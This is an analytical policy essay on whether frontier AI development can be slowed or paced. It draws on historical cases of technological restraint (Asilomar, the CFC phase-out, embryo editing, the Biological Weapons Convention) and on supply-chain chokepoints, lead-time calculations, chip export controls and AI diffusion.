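Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions can appear only in a certain order, because each depends on earlier ones, and that people usually make them soon after they become possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose civilisations had developed separately for over 10,000 years, both had irrigation, taxes, professional armies and cities laid out on grids. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train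 a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never built carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals to pull them, but Drago points out that people could have pushed carts. His example shows that a useful invention can go unused for centuries, although the Aztecs faced no pressure from rivals who had carts.

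Drago says AI's timing depended on choices that made little commercial sense. Google published the transformer, the design behind current language models, instead of keeping it secret. Donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and the company released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. He thinks such choices brought general AI forward by decades. That is hard to verify, but even a shift of a few years would matter to anyone who wants time to prepare.

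The essay's second argument is about attempts to control technology. Barnett and colleagues say that governments can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but nothing replaces nuclear weapons, so many countries built them. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but failed to contain Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, American efforts to restrict strong encryption collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring an advantage and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

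Drago objects that a claim about technology in general has become one about technologies with a quick, overwhelming advantage. He also calls it unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that any technology people gave up didn't offer enough. His objection is fair when applied to the essay's treatment of cloning. Someone could make the claim testable by naming the decisive technologies in advance, and nuclear weapons would surely be on the list. Governments failed to prevent these weapons, but they have limited their numbers and use. A commenter on a reply by Jan Kulveit, *Gradual Disempowerment*'s lead author, points out that there are fewer of them than at the height of the Cold War and that states have refrained from using them.

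Barnett and colleagues also accept that "delaying or regulating" a technology may be possible, which is all that pacing requires. Another commenter notes that China kept silk production from spreading west for centuries, although foreigners had enormous incentives to learn the secret. Even the single generation without cloned humans would be a long pause by the standards of AI, and people could use such a pause to study the risks of superintelligence.

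Kulveit mainly objects that the essay treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. He thinks that civilisation is gradually getting better at acting on purpose, and that a civilisation able to do so could choose among technologies. But he offers no measure of this trend, and his own paper gives reasons why AI might reverse it.

Even if no one could change where AI development ends up, how it gets there could matter a great deal. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts that technology largely shapes society but compares AI with the end of British rule. Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. The effects of an invention can also vary from place to place. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but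 they had to make thousands of characters, so movable type changed China much less than Europe.

Drago's best evidence that people can steer technology is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power long before they could compete with fossil fuels, and eventually they became cheap. He wants them to do the same for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues reply that a cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any workers. If they are right, tools for workers might need support indefinitely, whereas solar panels needed it only until they could compete.

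### When competition takes over

The political scientist Allan Dafoe explains in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) how technology can seem to control people even though people make all the decisions. Societies and firms can choose many different tools, but those that choose less effective ones lose wars or customers, and then have to copy their rivals or give way to them. Dafoe calls this "military–economic adaptationism". The art-loving rats in Alexander's essay lose out by the same process.

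Dafoe adds that how much choice a historian sees depends on the scale of analysis. Over centuries and across continents, competition removes many of the differences between societies. A historian studying one company or city over a few years will see more room for politics and personal choice. Strong military or economic competition also narrows the choices, so the same technology can be optional in one period and almost compulsory in another.

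One commenter on Kulveit's post cites Japan's long isolation after the civil wars of the 16th century as evidence that a society can do fairly well without adopting every advance. Japanese gunmakers fell behind Europe's, but this did little harm while the shoguns faced little foreign threat, as was the case for over two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, holding back soon became too dangerous, and within a few decades Japan had built railways, factories and a modern navy.

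How hard it is to restrain a technology depends partly on what those who forgo it lose and how soon. Whether restraint lasts also depends on how many people could develop or use the technology anyway, whether others would notice, and who could punish them. These conditions differed greatly in four of the best-known attempts at restraint.

### Biologists postpone their own experiments

By 1973 molecular biologists could join DNA from different species and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. In July 1974 eleven leading American scientists, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the second used DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

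Perhaps a few dozen laboratories had the skills and materials, and many of their leaders knew one another. Nobody could have seen a secret experiment on a laboratory bench, but a scientist who broke the pause would have gained little without publishing the result, and publication would have revealed the breach. The pause lasted about seven months with no known violation, and because everyone waited, nobody fell behind.

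In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under rules that required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw grants from anyone who ignored them.

Restraint became harder once there was money to be made. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier for the DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Harvard's team wanted to use human DNA, which required the strictest containment, so it flew to a British military laboratory. The start-up Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, which the NIH guidelines did not cover, and won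 the race in 1978.

The rules changed how companies and universities made insulin, but didn't keep anyone from making it. The NIH relaxed most of the rules over the following years because the feared accidents had not happened. Asilomar shows that a small group can start a short pause that almost everybody respects, but it is weak evidence about whether competitors would give up a valuable product for good.

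### Chemical companies stop making CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and put the bubbles in plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to end almost all production by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010.

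According to the United Nations' Ozone Secretariat, the world consumed about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs in 1986 and about 110,000 tonnes in 2001. Worldwide consumption nearly equals production, so production had also fallen by about 90%. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol.

The phase-out of CFCs is the clearest case of companies giving up a profitable product worldwide, but the conditions were unusually favourable. A few chemical companies made most of the supply, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. In 1986 the company said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. In 1988, soon after a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was declining, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

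The United States also had little reason to wait for others. In 1988 estimates that Barrett has highlighted, the US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of the cuts to the United States at $21 billion. It valued the benefits to Americans, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if everyone took part. In the five-developer example, this corresponds to harm so large that a developer stops racing even if nobody else does. The estimates extend far into the future and could be wrong by a wide margin, but the estimated benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the cost.

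Other countries had weaker reasons to act, so the treaty gave them incentives to join. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so an exporter that refused to join risked losing customers. Barrett regards these restrictions as central to the treaty's success. From 1990 a fund also helped poorer countries that joined to pay for the change.

Countries report their own production, but atmospheric measurements provide an independent check. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. The violation lasted for years, but the ozone layer could still recover, though more slowly. A delay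 that long might defeat an agreement on AI if a secret project could create an irreversible danger in the meantime.

### One scientist edits embryos

The gene-editing method CRISPR is cheap and easy to learn by the standards of genetics. By 2015 hundreds of laboratories could use it, and any that worked with a fertility clinic might have tried to create a child with edited genes, who could pass the changes on to later generations. At an international summit in December 2015, the organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to try to create such a child until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

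In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and some had advised against them, but none had made them public. The news came out when a journalist found documents in a register of clinical trials.

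The case resembles the unilateralist's curse. He Jiankui seems to have believed he was helping people, while others with similar skills had decided against such an experiment. The consensus restrained nearly everyone, but no one was assigned to watch for people who disagreed with it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later amended its criminal law to cover such experiments explicitly.

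Restraint continued after the breach, and by 2025 nobody else had announced the birth of a child from an edited embryo. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he planned to edit embryos for a pregnancy, but Russian officials objected, and there is no sign that he went ahead. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that, of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none expressly permitted it.

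Clinics have had little to lose by not editing embryos, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. But commercial pressure may be growing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. If parents came to believe that editing would make their children healthier or more intelligent, a ban could become much harder to maintain.

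### The Soviet Union breaks a treaty in secret

In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The country lost little because it already had nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers worried that cheap germ weapons would mainly help weaker states. His decision helped make possible the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975 and bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons.

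The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several Western scientists found this plausible. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik described the programme to British intelligence in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the outbreak had a military cause.

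The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In an assurance game, that belief is enough to ruin an agreement. The United States had in fact ended its offensive programme, but had no reliable way to prove it.

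Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat and could expose military and commercial secrets. Coe and Vaynman identified the same difficulty in arms control generally.

The Biological Weapons Convention has had some effect. Almost every state has joined, and governments accused of having biological weapons deny it instead of defending them. But the convention didn't stop the Soviet Union from running the largest biological weapons programme in history, and outsiders took well over a decade to learn its size.

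### Forgotten technologies and cheap sacrifices

These four cases are famous, so they may be unrepresentative. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, gives a wider list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). It includes human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power, gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population) and new recreational drugs. She finds human genetic modification especially striking because countries mostly avoid it even without a treaty, though it might make them more competitive.

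Her list also shows that restraint can be a mistake. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacterium kills 500,000 people a year worldwide, according to an estimate she cites.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that technological restraint has happened more often than talk of inevitability suggests. One reason people overlook it is that abandoned technologies leave few traces. The nuclear-powered bomber is far less well known than the jet engine, although the United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to build one before President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961.

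But the bomber also illustrates the opposite problem. It was heavy, dangerous and expensive, and long-range missiles could do the job better, so abandoning it shows little about whether a government could resist a more useful technology. Grace recognises this problem when she wonders whether biological and chemical weapons might not be very useful. Any list of cases of restraint will include many like these, because people give up a technology most readily when they gain little from it.

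Secret violations also make the record look better than it is. In 1985 a researcher could easily have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. Any breaches still hidden today would lead researchers to make the same mistake.

A fairer test would start with technologies that experts expected to spread and check whether they did. Nuclear weapons are one such technology, and a better example than the bomber because they bring a real military advantage. Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, though he had a reason to stress the danger because he wanted a treaty banning nuclear tests. Nine countries have them today, although many more could build them. South Africa made several bombs and dismantled them, and other states abandoned their programmes before they had a weapon. Alliances, export controls, inspections and the threat of sanctions probably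 all helped to limit the spread.

### What AI has in common with the successes

Frontier AI has some of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol. Few companies can build the most capable systems, and they depend on specialised chips that few suppliers can make. Governments could restrict the supply of these chips, much as the protocol restricted trade in CFCs. But scientists can detect CFC violations by measuring the atmosphere thousands of kilometres away, and AI violations leave no equivalent trace. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but the same building can run approved products or train a forbidden model, so inspectors face a problem closer to the one at Biopreparat. A scientist who broke the Asilomar guidelines would have revealed the breach by publishing, whereas an AI company can profit from a model, or use it to build the next one, without telling outsiders how it works.

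The successful agreements also prohibited things that were fairly easy to define, such as making CFC-11 or starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A limit on frontier AI would need a measure of capability or computing power that developers couldn't easily get around. When a rule covers only one method, competitors can switch to another, as Genentech did with its synthetic gene.

The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that were successfully restrained is how much a country could lose by holding back. Refrigerators worked without CFCs, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease could test embryos instead of editing them. Advanced AI might have no comparable substitute, and Barnett and colleagues expect any country that rejects it to fall far behind quickly. But their prediction is about countries that refuse to adopt AI. A country that slowed frontier development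 could still use existing systems in its hospitals and factories, and it would lose much less if its main rivals slowed down too.

Better evidence of danger could also make restraint more attractive. DuPont defended CFCs for more than a decade and changed course when the damage became hard to dispute. Much of the evidence about AI's worst risks comes from arguments and small-scale tests. Waiting for proof would be riskier than it was with ozone if that proof might come from a catastrophe.

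Even with strong evidence, AI companies would have more to lose than DuPont, which could give up the 2% of its revenue that came from CFCs and sell the replacements. A company that works only on frontier AI has no other business to rely on, so a coalition could recruit such companies more easily if it let them keep earning money from their existing models.

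## Who holds the decisions in the AI industry

The number of companies and governments a coalition would need depends on how the AI industry divides its work. Building a frontier model takes machines that print circuits on silicon, factories that run those machines, chip designs, data centres, money and researchers. Some of these inputs have only one supplier, while others have dozens.

### From lithography machines to users

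The chip supply chain is narrowest near its start. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells these machines. Its biggest customers include TSMC in Taiwan, which earned about 70% of the world's contract chip-making revenue in 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is even higher.

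Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers buy. It could slow OpenAI or Meta by refusing to supply them, but it has less power over Google, which designs its own AI chips. TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and Google, so it could slow nearly every AI developer.

Many developers rent computing power in other companies' data centres, known as the cloud. Chatham House, a British policy institute, names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the main suppliers. Synergy Research Group put their combined share of the cloud market at 63% in late 2025.

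A few firms also do most of the spending. Chatham House cites an early estimate that the biggest data-centre companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, but their plans soon exceeded it. After the first quarter, Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone planned to spend $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*).

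| Stage | Who decides | What one of them could do by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Stop the growth of advanced chip making, but slowly |
| Chip making | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Cut off most new AI chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon and others | Delay developers that lack their own designs |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller suppliers | Disrupt its tenants until they move |
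| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with others close behind | Delay the frontier by weeks or a few months |
| Open-weight models | Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | Very little |
| Use | Hundreds of millions of people and businesses | Change how its own staff or family use AI |

The companies with the most power over the AI industry would take the longest to affect it. If ASML stopped selling chipmaking machines tomorrow, TSMC would keep running the ones it has, and developers would keep using the chips they own. A cloud company could cut off a customer within hours, but the customer would start looking for another supplier the same day.

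ASML, TSMC and Nvidia would also lose much of their income if they refused to sell, so governments are more likely than the companies to use these chokepoints. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The United States, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have similar power over other parts of the supply chain.

A government can also act directly on a developer. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a directive from the US government, as ProPakistani reported. Customers could switch to an OpenAI model that was about as capable, but OpenAI is also American, so the US government could have given it a similar order.

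A government may have the power to stop an AI company but lack the expertise to supervise it. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years. Chatham House says that major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. Governments often have to rely on what developers say about their own systems.

### Researchers, investors and customers

Employees have little influence individually but can have a lot together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within five days. The same number of employees could presumably have demanded a slower training schedule, but they would have been harder to organise for that purpose because many of them owned shares that would lose value if the company fell behind.

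Even a few recruits may influence a company's practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei runs Anthropic, so this is a claim about his own influence, and accounts from the other companies would be useful. The claim is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice. A rival might publish more safety research to recruit a sought-after scientist, but it would be very unlikely to give up its next model to do so.

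Amodei also admits that although Anthropic can raise standards more easily when it is the leading company, its lead speeds up the whole field. A researcher who joins the most careful company may therefore make the industry more careful while also speeding it up.

AI development depends on fewer investors than it first appears. The largest data-centre companies fund most of their spending from existing businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software, so an outside investor who refuses to buy their shares barely affects them. They have also invested in the developers that rent computing capacity from them. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each put billions into Anthropic. If these three agreed to fund only slower development, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to replace them. But Google and Microsoft also build AI models, so they compete with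 the developers they fund.

A customer who cancels a subscription takes away a tiny part of a company's income and usually gives it to a rival. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly. Such alternatives make it easier for customers to boycott a company, but they also mean that a company that holds back may lose its customers quickly, which is one reason unilateral restraint is expensive.

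### How long a lead lasts

The sooner another company can match the leading AI developer, the more replaceable that developer is. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 other models had taken the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days.

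These figures overstate how replaceable companies are, because a model often loses first place to a newer one from the same company. OpenAI held first place for more than six months, with o1-mini leading for 96 days and then o1 for another 98.

A pause is better judged by how long a rival takes to match the leader's best model. In the several cases that Epoch's scores show between October 2025 and June 2026, this took from 23 days (OpenAI overtaking Google's Gemini 3 Pro) to 84 days (Anthropic passing OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro). It is therefore reasonable, and perhaps slightly generous, to assume that the leading company is two months ahead.

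Some of these changes at the top are too small to mean much. Epoch counts any increase as a new lead, and its scores shift slightly when it adds tests. In one edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, while ProPakistani reported a one-point lead for Fable 5.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI compared the two groups between January and May 2026. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one when its scores were no longer clearly worse. By that test the average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the lag was six months.

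Other measures give a similar range. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. For cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that their developers can't see in advance, and closed developers sometimes withhold their best models.

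If one company withholds a dangerous capability, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar one within about half a year. The company can use that time to warn people and repair weaknesses. It could prevent the spread only if open-weight developers held back too.

Better methods help trailing companies catch up by reducing the computing power needed for a given result. In 2024, Epoch researchers estimated that this requirement had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a company with a quarter of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in about 16 months without buying more chips.

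A later study suggests that small companies benefit less from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains from 2012 to 2023 came from methods whose savings grow with the computing power a developer uses. Progress for small models was much slower than earlier estimates implied. Better methods are therefore more likely to bring a well-funded rival close to the leader than a newcomer with few chips.

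### What a pause can achieve

These lead times limit what restraint can do. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same speed. The leader stops for *T* months and then resumes where it left off.

Suppose the leader stops for *T* months and its rival needs *L* months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If *T* is shorter than *L*, the leader starts again before the rival catches up, and every later advance comes *T* months late. If *T* is longer, the rival takes the lead, and every later advance comes *L* months late because the rival was always going to reach it *L* months after the leader. The pause therefore delays the frontier by the smaller of *T* and *L*.

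For the American companies as a group, *L* is their lead over China. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. The limit then gives these results:

| Who pauses | Length of pause | Lead | Longest delay to the frontier | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 6 weeks | 2 months | 6 weeks | Under 3 weeks ahead |
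| Leading company | 6 months | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months behind |
| All US developers | 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months behind |
| All US developers | 6 months | 7 months | 6 months | 1 month ahead |
| All US developers | 12 months | 7 months | 7 months | 5 months behind |
| All US developers | 12 months | 14 months | 12 months | 2 months ahead |

A company that develops AI at half speed for a year falls as far behind its normal schedule as one that stops for six months.

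A single company can delay the frontier by a few weeks and still be ahead, as long as its lead is longer than the pause. Six weeks could be enough to test a model more thoroughly or repair a known fault. But after the first two months of a longer pause, the company falls further behind each week without slowing the frontier any further.

For a group, the relevant gap is between its best member and the best developer outside it. Nobody can measure it exactly, but Epoch's scores allow a rough estimate.

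 Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points corresponds to about six months. In mid-June 2026 the best models of the top five companies scored 161.3 (OpenAI), 161.0 (Anthropic), 155.1 (Google), 154.6 (Meta) and 153.2 (Alibaba). This gives the following limits for a long pause:

| Companies that pause | Best developer outside the group | Longest delay |
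|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic | About a week |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Google | About 5 months |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Meta | About 6 months |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Alibaba | About 7 months |

At that moment, OpenAI alone could have delayed the frontier by at most a week. An agreement with one competitor would have raised that limit to five months, and adding Google and Meta would have added only two more months. The scores are uncertain by several points and the ranking changes often, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. When two companies are level at the top and the rest are well behind, those two hold most of the power to slow the frontier.

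A group that could delay AI development might still not want to. This calculation shows only how much delay a group could cause, while the minimum coalition depends on whether its members would gain from restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, would both have lost their lead to Google by pausing for more than five months.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead over China wouldn't let American companies provide that much time by themselves if Chinese developers kept their speed. Amodei accepts this limit, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, and his plan also includes coordination with China. The American and Chinese governments have begun talks on AI.

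### When rivals copy or speed up

If the leading AI developer paused, its rivals would probably change speed. Those that learn from the leader would have less to learn from, and those that compete for its customers might invest more.

Chinese developers learn from American ones through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can also read published research, buy training data after its price has fallen, and perhaps steal secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, measured by public releases, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. It concludes that the United States could slow down and keep more of its lead than most people expect.

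How much this changes the limit depends on what the leader stops doing. If it stops training but leaves its current model on sale, a rival can keep copying that model until it has nearly caught up. Suppose the rival advances at half its normal speed after catching up, because it has nobody left to follow. If the leader is two months ahead and pauses for six, the rival catches up after two months and makes two months' progress in the remaining four. By the end of the pause, the frontier is four months behind schedule, compared with two if the rival had kept its normal speed. For a 12-month American pause with a seven-month lead, the delay grows from seven months to nine and a half.

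If the leader keeps training but releases its models later, a rival immediately has less to copy. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding each model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between them and the American companies might hardly change. But this would delay only the public's and foreign rivals' access to the models. A company could still use its unreleased model to build the next one, so the most dangerous systems might arrive on the original schedule.

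Extra investment in rivals could cancel the benefit of a pause. Suppose a company with a two-month lead pauses for six months, and its customers and investors move to a rival, which uses their money to progress 50% faster. The rival makes nine months' progress during the pause. Two months of that progress only closes the gap, so the rival ends seven months past the point where the leader stopped. Without the pause, the frontier would have advanced only six months.

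Whether a rival could speed up that much depends partly on chips. If a company stops training and gives up its rented computing power, competitors can rent it. If the company instead uses the same chips to serve its customers, it keeps its income and frees nothing for rivals. Parrack (2026) proposes this second approach in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, with limits on research while companies continue to sell and use AI.

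Parrack also argues that a steadier pace may not slow OpenAI much, because the company has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If pacing prevented such setbacks, it would make up for part of the delay it caused. That would reassure a company worried about its position, but would be less welcome to someone who wants the frontier to arrive later.

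### Export controls as a test of a chokepoint

The most important attempt to use a chokepoint in AI is the American effort to limit China's access to advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools needed to make them. It later closed loopholes and extended the restrictions to the fast memory that AI chips need. The rules also cover many products that foreign companies make with American technology.

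Anthropic has been one of the strongest supporters of these controls. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company before a US Senate committee, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor Washington could control. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies have a large lead in computing power and should not squander it. The company would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, so its view needs checking against other evidence.

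The United States has much more computing power than China. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of about sixteen to one between the two countries' top laboratories. That estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls don't account for all of the gap, since American companies also have more money to spend.

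Each step in AI capability needs several times as much computing power as the last, so a developer's lead grows much more slowly than its advantage in computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteen-to-one advantage over China should produce a lead of about 13 months, though distillation erases about half of it. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, it adds a little over three months, so cutting the advantage to eight to one would shorten the 13-month lead to about ten. An imperfect chokepoint on computing power can therefore still cause some delay, and tightening it may gain less time than its supporters hope.

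Smugglers brought AI chips into China in 2024, and a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the number at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. Chinese companies can also rent advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes this loophole as hard to close, especially since Trump's 2025 trade war alienated many countries in the region.

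Washington has changed its policy on chip exports several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and in May it dropped a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. It allowed H20 sales again in July. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to China in return for a share of the revenue. By September 2026, NDTV reported, Beijing was avoiding the H200 to help its own chip industry grow.

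China is trying to remove the chokepoint. Huawei designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Chinese factories make advanced chips with older lithography machines, though at higher cost and in smaller numbers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips. If the engineers succeed within a few years, the Netherlands and the United States will lose much of their hold over Chinese chip making.

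ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises Anthropic's case for assuming that transformative AI is about two years away and that everything decisive will happen in that time. It notes that Amodei had already told a similar story of two futures in January 2025. The timeline matters because chip controls are most useful in a short contest. They deprive China of chips immediately, but they also give it a reason to build its own supply, and a longer contest gives it more time to do so.

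China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for products such as guided missiles and drones. In 2025 it agreed to keep supplying them in return for lower tariffs. An analyst quoted by NDTV says that Washington must now act cautiously, and that American data centres also depend on Chinese components. Each government can hurt the other, which limits what either can do alone. This leverage might also give them something to trade in an agreement.

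Chip controls do not stop a Chinese company from copying a model that Americans sell. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for tighter controls in July 2026 because its Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, but ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access through other countries. Anthropic and OpenAI now also hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguard.

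The chip export controls show that a few governments can change how fast others develop AI. China would probably be closer to the frontier without the controls. But the US government has used them to extend the American lead, while American developers have been free to train with as many chips as they could buy. To slow development at the frontier, it would have to place a similar limit on its own companies. That would be easier to enforce than limits abroad, because these companies run large, visible data centres under American law, but it would need far more political support.

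### If adoption matters more than invention

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give reasons to see the number of decision-makers as a protection, though it has so far looked like an obstacle. They expect AI to spread as electricity and computers did, with people and organisations staying in control and most jobs gradually turning into supervising AI systems.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion, three steps that people often treat as one. Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, explains them with the example of legal research. A new language model is an invention, and a research tool built on it is an innovation. Diffusion happens only when law firms use the tool widely, which requires them to trust it, train their staff and change how they work. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to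 take decades.

If they are right, the race to build the most capable model matters less than it seems to. Thousands of hospitals, courts, banks and schools choose separately what to let AI do. Other hospitals can learn from one that adopts a bad system, and no laboratory can impose its product on every institution. The most advanced models could improve quickly while the parts of society that matter most to people changed slowly enough to correct mistakes.

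It would also mean that a country would lose less by slowing AI development. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable systems and China as betting on adoption, particularly in manufacturing and machines. If China's bet is the better one, a lead of a few months in capability is worth little. Parrack adds that even if Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as much AI. A government that slowed research but kept putting AI to use would then give up much less than talk of a race implies.

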